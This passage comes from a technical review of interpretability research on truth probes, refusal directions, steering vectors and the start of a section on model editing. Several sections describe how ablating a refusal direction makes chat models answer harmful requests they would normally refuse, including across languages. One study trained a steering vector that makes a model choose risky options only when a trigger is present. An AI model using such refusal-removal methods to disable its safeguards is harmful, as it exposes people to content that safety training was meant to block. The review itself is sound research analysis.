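Even a direction that transfers to new domains may not represent truth. A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct and its wrong ones to be wrong. A probe trained on correctness could therefore learn the model's opinion of its answer instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by looking at cases where they conflict:

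| | Model judges its answer correct | Model judges its answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C | D |

A probe for truth should rank B above C, and a probe for the model's own judgement should rank C above B.

Lu tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, chose one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each one. Lu used only the confident judgements, and took the activations from the end of each answer, before the model saw the request to judge it.

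Lu first took the difference in means between correct and wrong answers, without using the judgements. Trained in one domain and tested in the other, this direction ranked C above B in all eight combinations of model and domain, with an AUROC of 0.57–0.87. When the truth and the model's opinion differed, the direction tended to match the opinion.

Lu then estimated a correctness direction that gives the two judgements equal weight:

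t = ((μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D))/2

Here μ_A is the mean activation in group A, and so on. If we treat the model's judgement as the context, this is plain averaging. The first difference compares correct and wrong answers that the model believes, and the second compares those it rejects. Lu estimated a direction for the judgement in the same way:

j = ((μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D))/2

The judgement direction transferred between the two domains in every case, with an AUROC of 0.57–0.93 for ranking C above B. The correctness direction had an AUROC of only 0.17–0.44 for ranking B above C, so it still tended to follow the model's judgement. Lu found similar results for both directions on two other benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The results also held after controlling for the answer's length and its probability under the model.

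It may seem odd that averaging didn't remove the effect of the model's judgement. The reason is that t and j can overlap. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

μ_B − μ_C = t − j

If t and j are perpendicular, the average score along t is higher in B than in C. But if j is long enough and points partly the same way as t, the order reverses. For example, if t = (1, 0) and j = (2, 2), then μ_B − μ_C is (−1, −2), so C scores higher than B along t. B scores higher than C along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to j.

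Averaging keeps unequal label shares from letting the gap between contexts affect the estimated direction, but it doesn't make the direction perpendicular to that gap. The correctness direction could still rank correct answers above wrong ones within the group the model believes and within the group it rejects, while failing on comparisons between the two groups. Lu's results therefore don't rule out a transferable correctness direction in the activations. One way to look for it would be to remove the part of t along j and test the remainder in a new domain.

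The questions in this study are also unusual, because the model had to give both right and wrong answers to each and be confident in its judgements. Lu does not estimate how often truth and the model's judgement conflict in ordinary use. Still, the results make earlier findings harder to interpret. Azizian and colleagues labelled the models' own answers by whether they were correct, so the transfer they found between similar tasks could come partly from the models' judgement. Marks and Tegmark used simple facts, on which truth and the model's opinion nearly always agree, so their data cannot distinguish the two.

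How much this matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A lie detector should track what the model believes, even when the belief is wrong, but a probe for detecting factual errors has to track the truth, because a probe that tracks belief would miss the model's confident errors.

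## Refusal: separate directions and mixed-source directions

A chat model may refuse a request because it is harmful, lacks necessary information, or asks for something the model can't do. We can treat each reason as a context and estimate a separate direction from its prompts. As with truthfulness, these directions may share a component, or a direction that covers all of them may just combine several unrelated ones.

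Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a single direction controlled refusal in the chat models they tested. They computed it as the difference between the models' mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later researchers agree that a single direction can have these effects, but they have found several such directions, which vary with the kind of request.

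### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates directions for 11 kinds of refusal, using prompts from four datasets. Some kinds concern safety, such as refusing to help with crimes or hate speech. Others concern incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks a text model can't perform, and questions that treat the model as a person. Each direction is the mean activation on 32 prompts the model should decline minus the mean activation on 32 harmless prompts.

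In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were almost parallel (0.92), while the direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular (−0.06) to a direction from XSTest, a dataset of unsafe prompts and harmless lookalikes. Safety and content-policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals of requests that the model can't fulfil or understand formed another. Directions from repeated samples of the same kind had cosines of 0.97–0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

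Part of the agreement may come from the choice of harmless prompts. Ten of the 11 directions used harmless prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, and nine of those ten used refused prompts from other datasets, so each of the nine also reflects differences between WildGuardMix and another dataset. The published cosines are consistent with this. The four directions from SorryBench, another safety dataset, have an average cosine of 0.48 with the four directions for non-safety refusals, while the safety direction built entirely from WildGuardMix averages 0.24 with those four. The SorryBench prompts may also have more in common with the non-safety prompts than the WildGuardMix prompts do.

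When Joad and colleagues added the directions to the models' activations, nearly all had the same effect. In Gemma, refusal rates rose to 92–100% on prompts it should refuse and 93–100% on harmless ones. They conclude that the directions work like a single control for whether the model refuses. But once a model refuses almost everything, differences between directions are hard to see. At a lower strength, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 47% with the direction for incomplete requests to 100% with three of the safety directions. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests didn't raise the refusal rate.

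The directions also affected the reasons given for refusing. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its lack of abilities, while most safety directions produced refusals that cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the first direction produced mostly safety refusals.

The researchers tested whether the directions reflect the reason for refusing rather than the topic. They rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings changed only 4 to 7 responses, and two had no clear effect, so the evidence that the directions reflect the reason for refusing is modest.

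### Shared and specific features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, each with its own direction. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features to find out why different refusal directions have such similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered.

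The 11 lists of the top 1,000 features shared 878–893 features. The rest appeared in only some of the lists and included features for requests to draw pictures or pick stocks. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared core with a tail of specific features, which resembles the shared-plus-specific model of directions.

The size of the core may be misleading, though. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that an autoencoder from the same collection has only about 91 features active at a time. Many of the top 1,000 may therefore rarely or never be active on these prompts. Their scores would be tied near zero, and if the ranking broke ties in a fixed order, the same inactive features would appear in every list. Overlap among the top 10 or 50 features would be better evidence.

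A shared feature also doesn't necessarily have a single meaning. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each feature from the prompts that activated it most. The model labelled one feature as harmful public communications when they used all the data, but as requests for unsupported formats when they used only one dataset.

### Directions from one source and from several

Removing a direction gave much less uniform results than adding one. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and measured the share of normally refused prompts that the model stopped refusing. Removing a direction from a single source stopped 0–74% of refusals, depending on the model and the source. In the paper's main results, removing a direction from a pool of all 11 kinds stopped 70–87%, which the researchers take as evidence of a substantial shared component.

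For the difference in means, pooling an even mix of kinds that share the same harmless prompts gives the same direction as averaging their separate directions, so this result isn't by itself evidence for pooling over averaging. In the experiment the two directions would differ somewhat, because XSTest had its own harmless prompts and the researchers drew new samples for the mix. They didn't test the average of the 11 directions.

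The sampling details in the appendix also don't match the main results. The figure of 87% for Qwen appears there for a direction built from WildGuardMix alone. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five draws from a mixed pool that had to meet extra selection criteria. Evenly mixed pools without those criteria did much worse:

| Prompts used for the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
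|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal (range of 11) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| "Mixed-source" direction in the main results | 87% | 70% | 81% |
| Even mix, 3 prompts per kind (mean of 5 draws) | 35% | 38% | 46% |
| Even mix, 5 prompts per kind (mean of 5 draws) | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Another selection from WildGuardMix alone | 87% | 61% | 76% |

The smaller even mixes still did better on average than all 11 separate directions in Gemma and most of them in the other two models, so mixing sources may help. But it can't be the whole explanation, because two directions built from WildGuardMix alone changed 2% and 76% of refusals in Gemma. The choice of prompts within a source therefore mattered at least as much. The even mixes also used the same harmless prompts as the more successful of the two, which may explain some of the mixes' advantage.

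The average of the separate directions does not seem to be especially effective. Larger mixes estimate it more precisely, yet they did worse in all three models. The published cosines also suggest this. In Gemma, the direction from the safety prompts in the CoCoNot dataset has a cosine of 0.96 with the average of all 11 directions, each first scaled to length one, yet removing it changed only 0.4% of refusals. Either removing the average would also have little effect, or small changes in a direction make a large difference to the result. The spread across draws from the even mix in Qwen, from 17% to 64%, supports the second explanation.

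These experiments support averaging as much as pooling, but neither very strongly. The equivalence also doesn't extend to trained probes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two directions that separate refusals from wrong answers, the mean difference and the direction of a trained probe. The mean difference had 96% of its length in the plane where activations vary most, compared with 47% for the probe's direction.

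### Refusals with matched controls

Most of the 11 kinds of refusal had no harmless prompts of their own. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has a request the model can't answer, for example because it concerns a fictional person, and a similar one that it should refuse for safety or privacy reasons. Both requests come with an answerable version that differs as little as possible, so every direction is computed by comparing prompts on the same topic and in the same form.

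In six models, the cosine between the knowledge direction and the safety direction peaked at 0.70–0.79. Son and colleagues also scaled both directions to length one, averaged them, and found that each had a projection of 0.92–0.95 onto the average. They conclude that the dominant part of each direction is shared, but the projection gives no information beyond the cosine, because it always equals √((1 + cosine)/2), which is 0.71 even for two perpendicular directions. In the shared-plus-specific model, a cosine of 0.75 means the shared part makes up three quarters of each direction's squared length.

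Probes trained on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component.

However, the asymmetry may be partly because knowledge refusals are easier to detect than safety refusals. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of refusal were about 96% accurate for knowledge and 84% for safety. Assuming a cosine of 0.75 between the two directions and equal noise along every axis, the earlier formula for transfer error predicts 90% accuracy from safety to knowledge and 77% from knowledge to safety. This difference in how easily they are detected would explain about half the observed gap, even if both directions contained the same shared component.

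The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the model's late layers. In those layers, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two directions separated words about law and privacy from words about availability. Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model commits to refusing before it specifies the reason.

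They kept only prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so their results may not hold for borderline requests.

Khindkar and Povarova found less overlap between refusals of harmful requests and refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, the trained directions for these two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.25. But these directions have 3,584 dimensions and were trained on only ten prompts per category. Even for harmful requests alone, the trained direction and the mean difference had a cosine of only 0.68, so much of the angle between the categories could be estimation error.

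Their interventions are better evidence that the categories differ. Suppressing features associated with harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model's instructions at 100%. Suppressing features associated with questions about the instructions lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, but refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. With this second set of features suppressed, however, the model mostly gave evasive answers instead of formal refusals and rarely complied.

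Khindkar and Povarova also added the mean difference for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about its instructions. The model still refused at least 80% of the time, but words about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.1–2.2. The count includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Each experiment used only ten test prompts, so these results are preliminary, but they agree with Joad and colleagues' finding that directions influence how a model refuses.

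### Perceived harm and the decision to refuse

The usual refusal direction compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. These two groups differ in both harmfulness and behaviour. Write μ_HR for the mean activation of harmful refused prompts, μ_HA for harmful answered ones, and μ_BR and μ_BA for the corresponding benign prompts. As in Lu's analysis of correctness, we can define one direction for each difference:

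refusal = ((μ_HR − μ_HA) + (μ_BR − μ_BA))/2

harmfulness = ((μ_HR − μ_BR) + (μ_HA − μ_BA))/2

Adding the two gives μ_HR − μ_BA, so the usual direction is the sum of a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. Collecting more prompts of the same two types, or pooling them across datasets, would not separate refusal from harmfulness.

Joad and colleagues compared several of these differences in Gemma. The usual direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with μ_BR − μ_BA, the difference between refused and answered benign prompts. The difference between refused and answered harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.28 with that same benign difference. We can therefore learn little about why a model refuses harmless requests from a direction estimated on ordinary safety data.

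Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions also have different effects. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful. They also note that a model may judge a request harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that couples the two directions to make models safer.

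Harmfulness is also narrower than moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which information affects refusal in OLMo-3 by copying parts of the activations that represent moral content from one request to its partner in 42 matched pairs. Copying a larger part changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of the input that drives refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

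The other model families gave different results. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was inconclusive. What a refusal direction represents may therefore depend on the model as well as on the data.

### Refusal across languages

Comparing languages provides a cleaner test of a shared direction, because translating a prompt keeps the reason for refusing it fixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Removing a direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai eliminated most refusals across all the languages in which the models normally refuse harmful requests. The directions were nearly parallel.

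Models can still refuse less reliably in one language than another. Wang and colleagues scored how well harmful and harmless prompts separate, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. The score was 0.31–0.50 in English but 0.20–0.29 in German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two clusters. The concept can therefore have the same direction in two languages but shift activations less along it in one, leaving more harmful prompts short of the point where the model refuses.

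The exception was Yoruba, in which three models already complied with 57–83% of harmful requests. Directions from other languages still affected refusal in Yoruba, but adding them reduced compliance less than in the other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English.

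Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction also transferred well to English. The results for the Bashkir and Tajik directions are more mixed than Ivanova's conclusion that they don't reliably affect refusal in any language. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Removing the Bashkir direction raised it to 44% in Belarusian and barely changed it in English. Neither direction raised compliance noticeably in Bashkir or Tajik, where there were few refusals to remove.

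A likely reason is that the model never properly learned to refuse in these languages. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the finished model's refusal direction and that of its precursor before safety training. If refusal comes largely from later training, languages which that training didn't cover may have only a weak refusal direction to estimate. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was perpendicular to the English one at the depth where the two were compared, but more similar to it at another depth, so comparing them at one depth can miss some of the agreement.

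Averaging should work well across languages with nearly parallel directions, though it would mainly reduce noise. Adding languages in which the model rarely refuses could make the average worse. Suppose the English and Belarusian directions are parallel, and the Bashkir and Tajik ones are perpendicular to them and to each other. If all four have length one, their average has a cosine of 0.82 with the English direction, compared with 1 for the average of English and Belarusian alone. Leaving the vectors unscaled would help if the Bashkir and Tajik ones are shorter.

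### One concept or several?

Whether refusal is one concept depends partly on what the label means. If it means "the model is about to decline", harmful and incomplete requests are two contexts for the same concept. If it means "this request is harmful", incomplete requests are not examples of it, and including their direction in the average would mix two concepts. The results across languages fit one concept in many contexts, at least where the models have learned to refuse. The results across different reasons for refusing fit a partly shared decision with several distinct causes.

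A shared direction could also arise because refusals use similar words. Whatever the reason for refusing, the model has to prepare a reply such as "I'm sorry", and this alone could make activations similar just before the reply. But in the matched prompts from Son and colleagues, the knowledge and safety directions were most alike in the first half of the model, well before the output, which suggests that similar wording is not the full explanation.

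A leave-one-context-out test would show how far a shared direction extends to new kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues tested their mixed directions on the same 11 kinds that had supplied the prompts, so a combination of kind-specific directions could also have succeeded. Their published cosines allow a rough geometric version of the test. With all directions scaled to length one, the cosine between the average of ten and the eleventh ranges from 0.48 for XSTest to 0.95 for CoCoNot's safety prompts, with incomplete requests at 0.51. An average would thus capture a new kind of safety refusal much better if that kind resembled the existing ones. The effect on behaviour would still need testing, because removing even the direction closest to the average hardly affected refusals in Gemma.

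## Steering with shared, averaged and input-specific directions

A direction can detect a concept correctly in every context but fail to steer the model, as Ying and colleagues' general truth direction did. A probe works if its score correlates with the label, but steering works only if later layers respond to the direction in the intended way.

### Why the effect of a vector depends on the context

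Adding a small steering vector v to an activation h changes the probability of an output by about g·v, where g is the gradient of that probability with respect to h. Unlike a probe's weights, which are the same for every activation, g changes with h, so the same vector can have different effects in different prompts.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split this effect into three factors:

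effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

They measure a concept by the total probability P of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" for refusal. A model computes these probabilities from one score per token, called a logit.

- **Capacity** is how much v changes the logits, whichever tokens it favours.
- **Responsiveness** is √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.5 when P is one half, but only 0.03 when P is 0.001, so it is hard to promote a concept that the context makes very unlikely.
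- **Alignment** is the correlation between the change in a token's logit and whether the token expresses the concept. If it is negative, steering suppresses the concept.

In tests with 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The median number of directions to which the output was sensitive ranged from about 23 to 47 across the models, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. These directions varied with the context, and ordinary probe training does not favour them. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions of the same length. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, median steering performance improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

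Other experiments show the same gap between reading and steering. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth direction fitted on a mix of contexts predicted the label perfectly, but adding it at up to 8.6% of the typical activation length had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. The model never answered truthfully without steering, so the test could only detect an increase. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question.

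Better probes may still be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by removing such a direction in each of three models. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although even the weaker one predicted the label significantly better than chance. Removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate at which the model flipped its answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold for the probe score.

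A probe's weights also don't show which of its components the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues into sparse-autoencoder features. Features selected partly by their activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as those closest to the probe's direction.

The linear approximation also tells us when averaging should work. In context c, the average of K steering vectors has the effect

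g_c·(v₁ + … + v_K)/K = (g_c·v₁ + … + g_c·v_K)/K

The averaged vector's effect in a context c is the average of the effects that the separate vectors have there. Averaging therefore works in c if vectors from the other contexts also tend to work there. If only c's own vector has an effect, the average of K vectors has 1/K of that effect.

### One direction per question

Mehrafarin and Konstas found the clearest failure of averaging when they looked for directions that make a model answer correctly without writing out its reasoning. They started from the labels described earlier, in which an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning is "recovering" if copying it into an answer-only run gives the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise.

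For each question, they averaged the recovering activations to get c⁺ and the failed ones to get c⁻, and used d = c⁺ − 0.5·c⁻ as the question's direction. They then ran the answer-only prompt again and rotated the activation at the prompt's last token to point along d, without changing the activation's length. The model then generated text with no further intervention.

In Llama 3.1 8B, c⁺ and c⁻ are only about 27° apart. If they have equal length, d is 22° from c⁺ and 49° from c⁻, so subtracting half of c⁻ moves the target away from the failed activations while keeping it fairly close to the recovering ones.

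The table gives the mean accuracy over 25 tasks.

| Prompt and direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no rotation | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no rotation | 69% | 77% |
| Answer only, rotated to the question's c⁺ | 80% | 82% |
| Answer only, rotated to the question's d | 85% | 86% |
| Answer only, rotated to the question's c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Answer only, rotated to the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

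When each question was steered with its own direction, answers took 19 tokens on average, compared with 197 and 245 for step-by-step reasoning. The average of these directions did no better than leaving the activation unchanged, even though the researchers tested it on the same questions they had used to build it. Averaging would have kept any common part of the directions that was enough to produce correct answers.

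Arithmetic was a partial exception. In Llama, the average direction raised accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K word problems and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic. Steering with each question's own direction raised accuracy to 86% and 82%. With these directions, the model wrote short calculations before answering, so what they have in common may be a tendency to calculate first. On several other tasks the average direction lowered accuracy, for example from 71% to 42% at picking the humorous edit of a name.

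Cosine similarity between the means does not predict these results. In Llama, the recovering means of two questions from the same task have an average cosine of 0.83. The recovering and failed means of a single question have a cosine of 0.89, yet the recovering mean gives 80% accuracy and the failed mean 9%. Most of each mean is apparently common to late-layer activations, and the answer depends on the small remainder.

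That remainder may often be the answer, since the labels depend on knowing which answer is correct. On a true/false question, an activation counts as recovering if it makes the model output the right word, so d could represent that word. Averaging over questions with different answers would then cancel it. This fits the results for Boolean expressions, where the answer is always "True" or "False". Llama scored 100% on them with each question's own direction, using about three tokens, and 54% with the average. This explains the arithmetic results less completely, because the model still wrote out intermediate steps.

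One therefore cannot expect 85% accuracy on new questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a regression model to predict d from the answer-only prompt, but steering with its predictions left accuracy the same as with that prompt alone.

The intervention may also put the average at a disadvantage, because a full rotation replaces the activation's direction, including anything it represented about the question. An average over the task can't restore that information the way a question's own d can. Adding the average to the activation, or rotating only part of the way, might have worked better. The researchers tested partial rotations only with directions from the question itself.

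In the same data, probes transferred between tasks better than steering did. Probes that distinguished failed activations from recovering ones did better than chance on 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks in each model, with a mean AUROC of 0.66 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen. Steering Qwen on one task with the average direction from another lowered accuracy below the answer-only level in 465 of 600 pairs.

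### Different vectors with similar average effects

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that quite different vectors can also steer Llama 2 7B Chat about equally well. They used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one of the model's behaviours or attitudes. For each dataset, they used the same 250 samples to compute a mean difference for each of seven types of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

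The cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from all seven types shifted the model towards the intended answer on average, and none was clearly best. However, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two steering vectors can be equally good on average while helping on different questions. In his later thesis, Braun reports that datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Averaging two such vectors might make steering more consistent, because the average would have the mean of their effects on each question, but Braun did not test this.

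Agreement within the training data did predict success. The steering vector s is the mean of the differences between paired positive and negative activations. When these differences pointed in similar directions within a dataset, steering had larger effects and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

Disagreement among the differences also shortens their mean, s. If all the differences have length L, their mean cosine with s is exactly |s|/L. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as s in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. These ratios correspond to mean cosines of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25.

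Closer agreement doesn't always make steering more reliable, however. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely but didn't improve reliability, probably because every difference then included the contrast between the two instructions, whether or not that contrast affected the answer. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing datasets under one prompt type than for choosing a prompt type. The evidence is also correlational and comes from a single model.

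### Separate and pooled vectors for faithful reasoning

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from separate and pooled data. They inserted a cue pointing to a wrong answer into multiple-choice questions, and counted a model's written reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue. The four cues were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grader and an unethical insider tip.

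Each vector was the mean activation of responses that mentioned the cue minus the mean activation of responses that didn't. The researchers built a vector for each cue on GPQA, a dataset of science questions, and a vector for each dataset with the professor cue. They also built one vector from all the cues and one from all the datasets.

Steering worked reliably only in the largest of the three models, Gemma-3 12B. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of responses that mentioned the cue. Each separate vector was tested on its own cue or dataset, and each pooled vector on all of them.

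| Contexts | Separate vectors | Mean of separate results | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cues (professor, metadata, grader, insider tip) | 6, 4, 1, 18 | 7 | 8 |
| Three datasets (BBH, GPQA, MMLU) | 10, 6, 26 | 14 | 15 |

One pooled vector therefore did as well overall as a set of separate vectors. In the two smaller models, the pooled vectors changed the share by −2 to +2 points, so there was little effect to compare.

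The researchers did not test the average of the separate vectors, but their transfer results suggest that it would have worked too. A vector's effect depended mainly on the context in which they applied it. Across pairs of datasets, the transferred effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the effect of the transferred vector on its own dataset. For cues, the corresponding correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The 0.97 and 0.87 are inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. Using separate halves of the questions lowered them to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for cues, partly because the samples were smaller. If all the vectors have about the same effect in a given context, the linear approximation predicts that their average will also have that effect.

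The directions themselves were less consistent. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three cues had cosines of 0.49–0.82 with one another, while the grader vector had slightly negative cosines with all three. The vector from BBH (reasoning tasks) still worked on MMLU (exam questions), although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction.

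These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the vectors came from different layers, chosen by probe performance, and those from early layers were the least similar to the rest. When the researchers rebuilt the cue vectors from template responses at one middle layer, their average cosine similarity in Gemma-3 12B was 0.88. Second, the listed experiments don't include steering with random vectors. If almost any disturbance makes the model mention the cue more often on MMLU, then successful steering with two vectors there doesn't show that they represent the same thing.

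The choice of layer may also have limited the results, because probe performance did not predict steering performance. In Gemma-3 12B, the grader cue had the highest probe AUROC of the four cues (0.66) but the smallest steering effect.

### Optimised vectors

Researchers can find a steering vector by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations, adjusting the vector until the model assigns high probability to the desired output. Nguyen and colleagues built two such vectors, one optimized for responses that mentioned the specific cue and the other for a general statement about considering the hints in the problem.

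On MMLU in Gemma-3 12B, both optimised vectors and both kinds of mean difference raised the share of responses mentioning the cue by 24–28 percentage points. The optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean differences, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04, but this was measured on GPQA. The mean difference's effect on GPQA with the same cue was only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9, so "similar effects" there could mean that none of the vectors had much effect.

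Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a similar difference on another task. They trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of Python functions hidden behind codenames, then asked it to describe the functions. Training only a single vector, added wherever the codename appeared, was often enough for the model to identify the function, with no change to its weights.

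An alternative to optimising a vector is to average the activations for many uses of the function's real name and subtract the activation for the codename. This averaged vector also worked well in early layers. But the optimised vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, and were no closer to the averaged vector for their own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on the same function that differed only in random seed also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. Low cosine similarity between optimised vectors from two contexts is therefore weak evidence that the contexts differ.

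A fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. They added it to the last token in both cases, and it was almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so its effect depends on whether the trigger is among them.

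### Why unlike vectors can act alike

One explanation for these results is that most of a steering vector may have no effect. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Whenever such a v₀ exists, infinitely many vectors are equivalent in this approximation, and behaviour alone can't identify which one represents the concept.

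They compared mean differences with the main axis of variation in the activations, for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. As with the faithfulness vectors on GPQA, similar scores are convincing evidence only if both vectors clearly change the model's behaviour.

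If the explanation is right, averaging steering vectors can be useful even when their cosines are low. Suppose ten steering vectors of length one share the same effective part, which makes up 5% of each vector's squared length, and the rest of each vector is random and has no effect. Their pairwise cosines would be about 0.05. Averaging keeps the effective part and shrinks the rest. After the average is rescaled to length one, its effective part is 0.59 long, compared with 0.22 in each original vector, so it would steer 2.6 times as strongly.

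This argument applies to one context at a time because J depends on the activation. A component that does nothing in one prompt may have an effect in another, so two vectors that are equivalent on the test prompts could behave differently on other prompts.

### What the cosine guarantees

A high cosine between two steering vectors doesn't guarantee that they have similar effects. Suppose a steering vector makes an angle of 80° with the gradient g, so it has 17% of the largest effect possible for its length. A second vector of the same length, with a cosine of 0.89 to the first, is 27° away from it. Its angle with g can be anywhere from 53° to 107°, so its effect can range from 3.5 times as large to 1.7 times as large in the opposite direction. The two effects are guaranteed to have the same sign only if the cosine between the vectors is above 0.985. The recovering and failed means of a single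 question show that this matters in practice, although a full rotation is too large a change for the linear approximation to be exact.

Two vectors with a low cosine can have similar effects, because they may differ mainly in components that don't affect the model's output. Cosines are still useful for finding disagreement between vectors when the layer, estimator and prompt format are the same.

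A better way to predict whether an averaged vector will steer well is to measure transfer, by applying each context's vector in every other context and recording the change in behaviour. At small strengths, the mean of the results in a context approximates the averaged vector's effect there. Predicting the effect of stronger interventions requires testing the averaged vector itself.

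## Averaging and joint optimization in model editing

Researchers can change a model's weights instead of its activations, either to replace a single fact or to add a skill. Here too, they can average separate results or fit one result to all the data, and the best-known method for editing facts does both.

### ROME: an averaged key and a jointly optimised value

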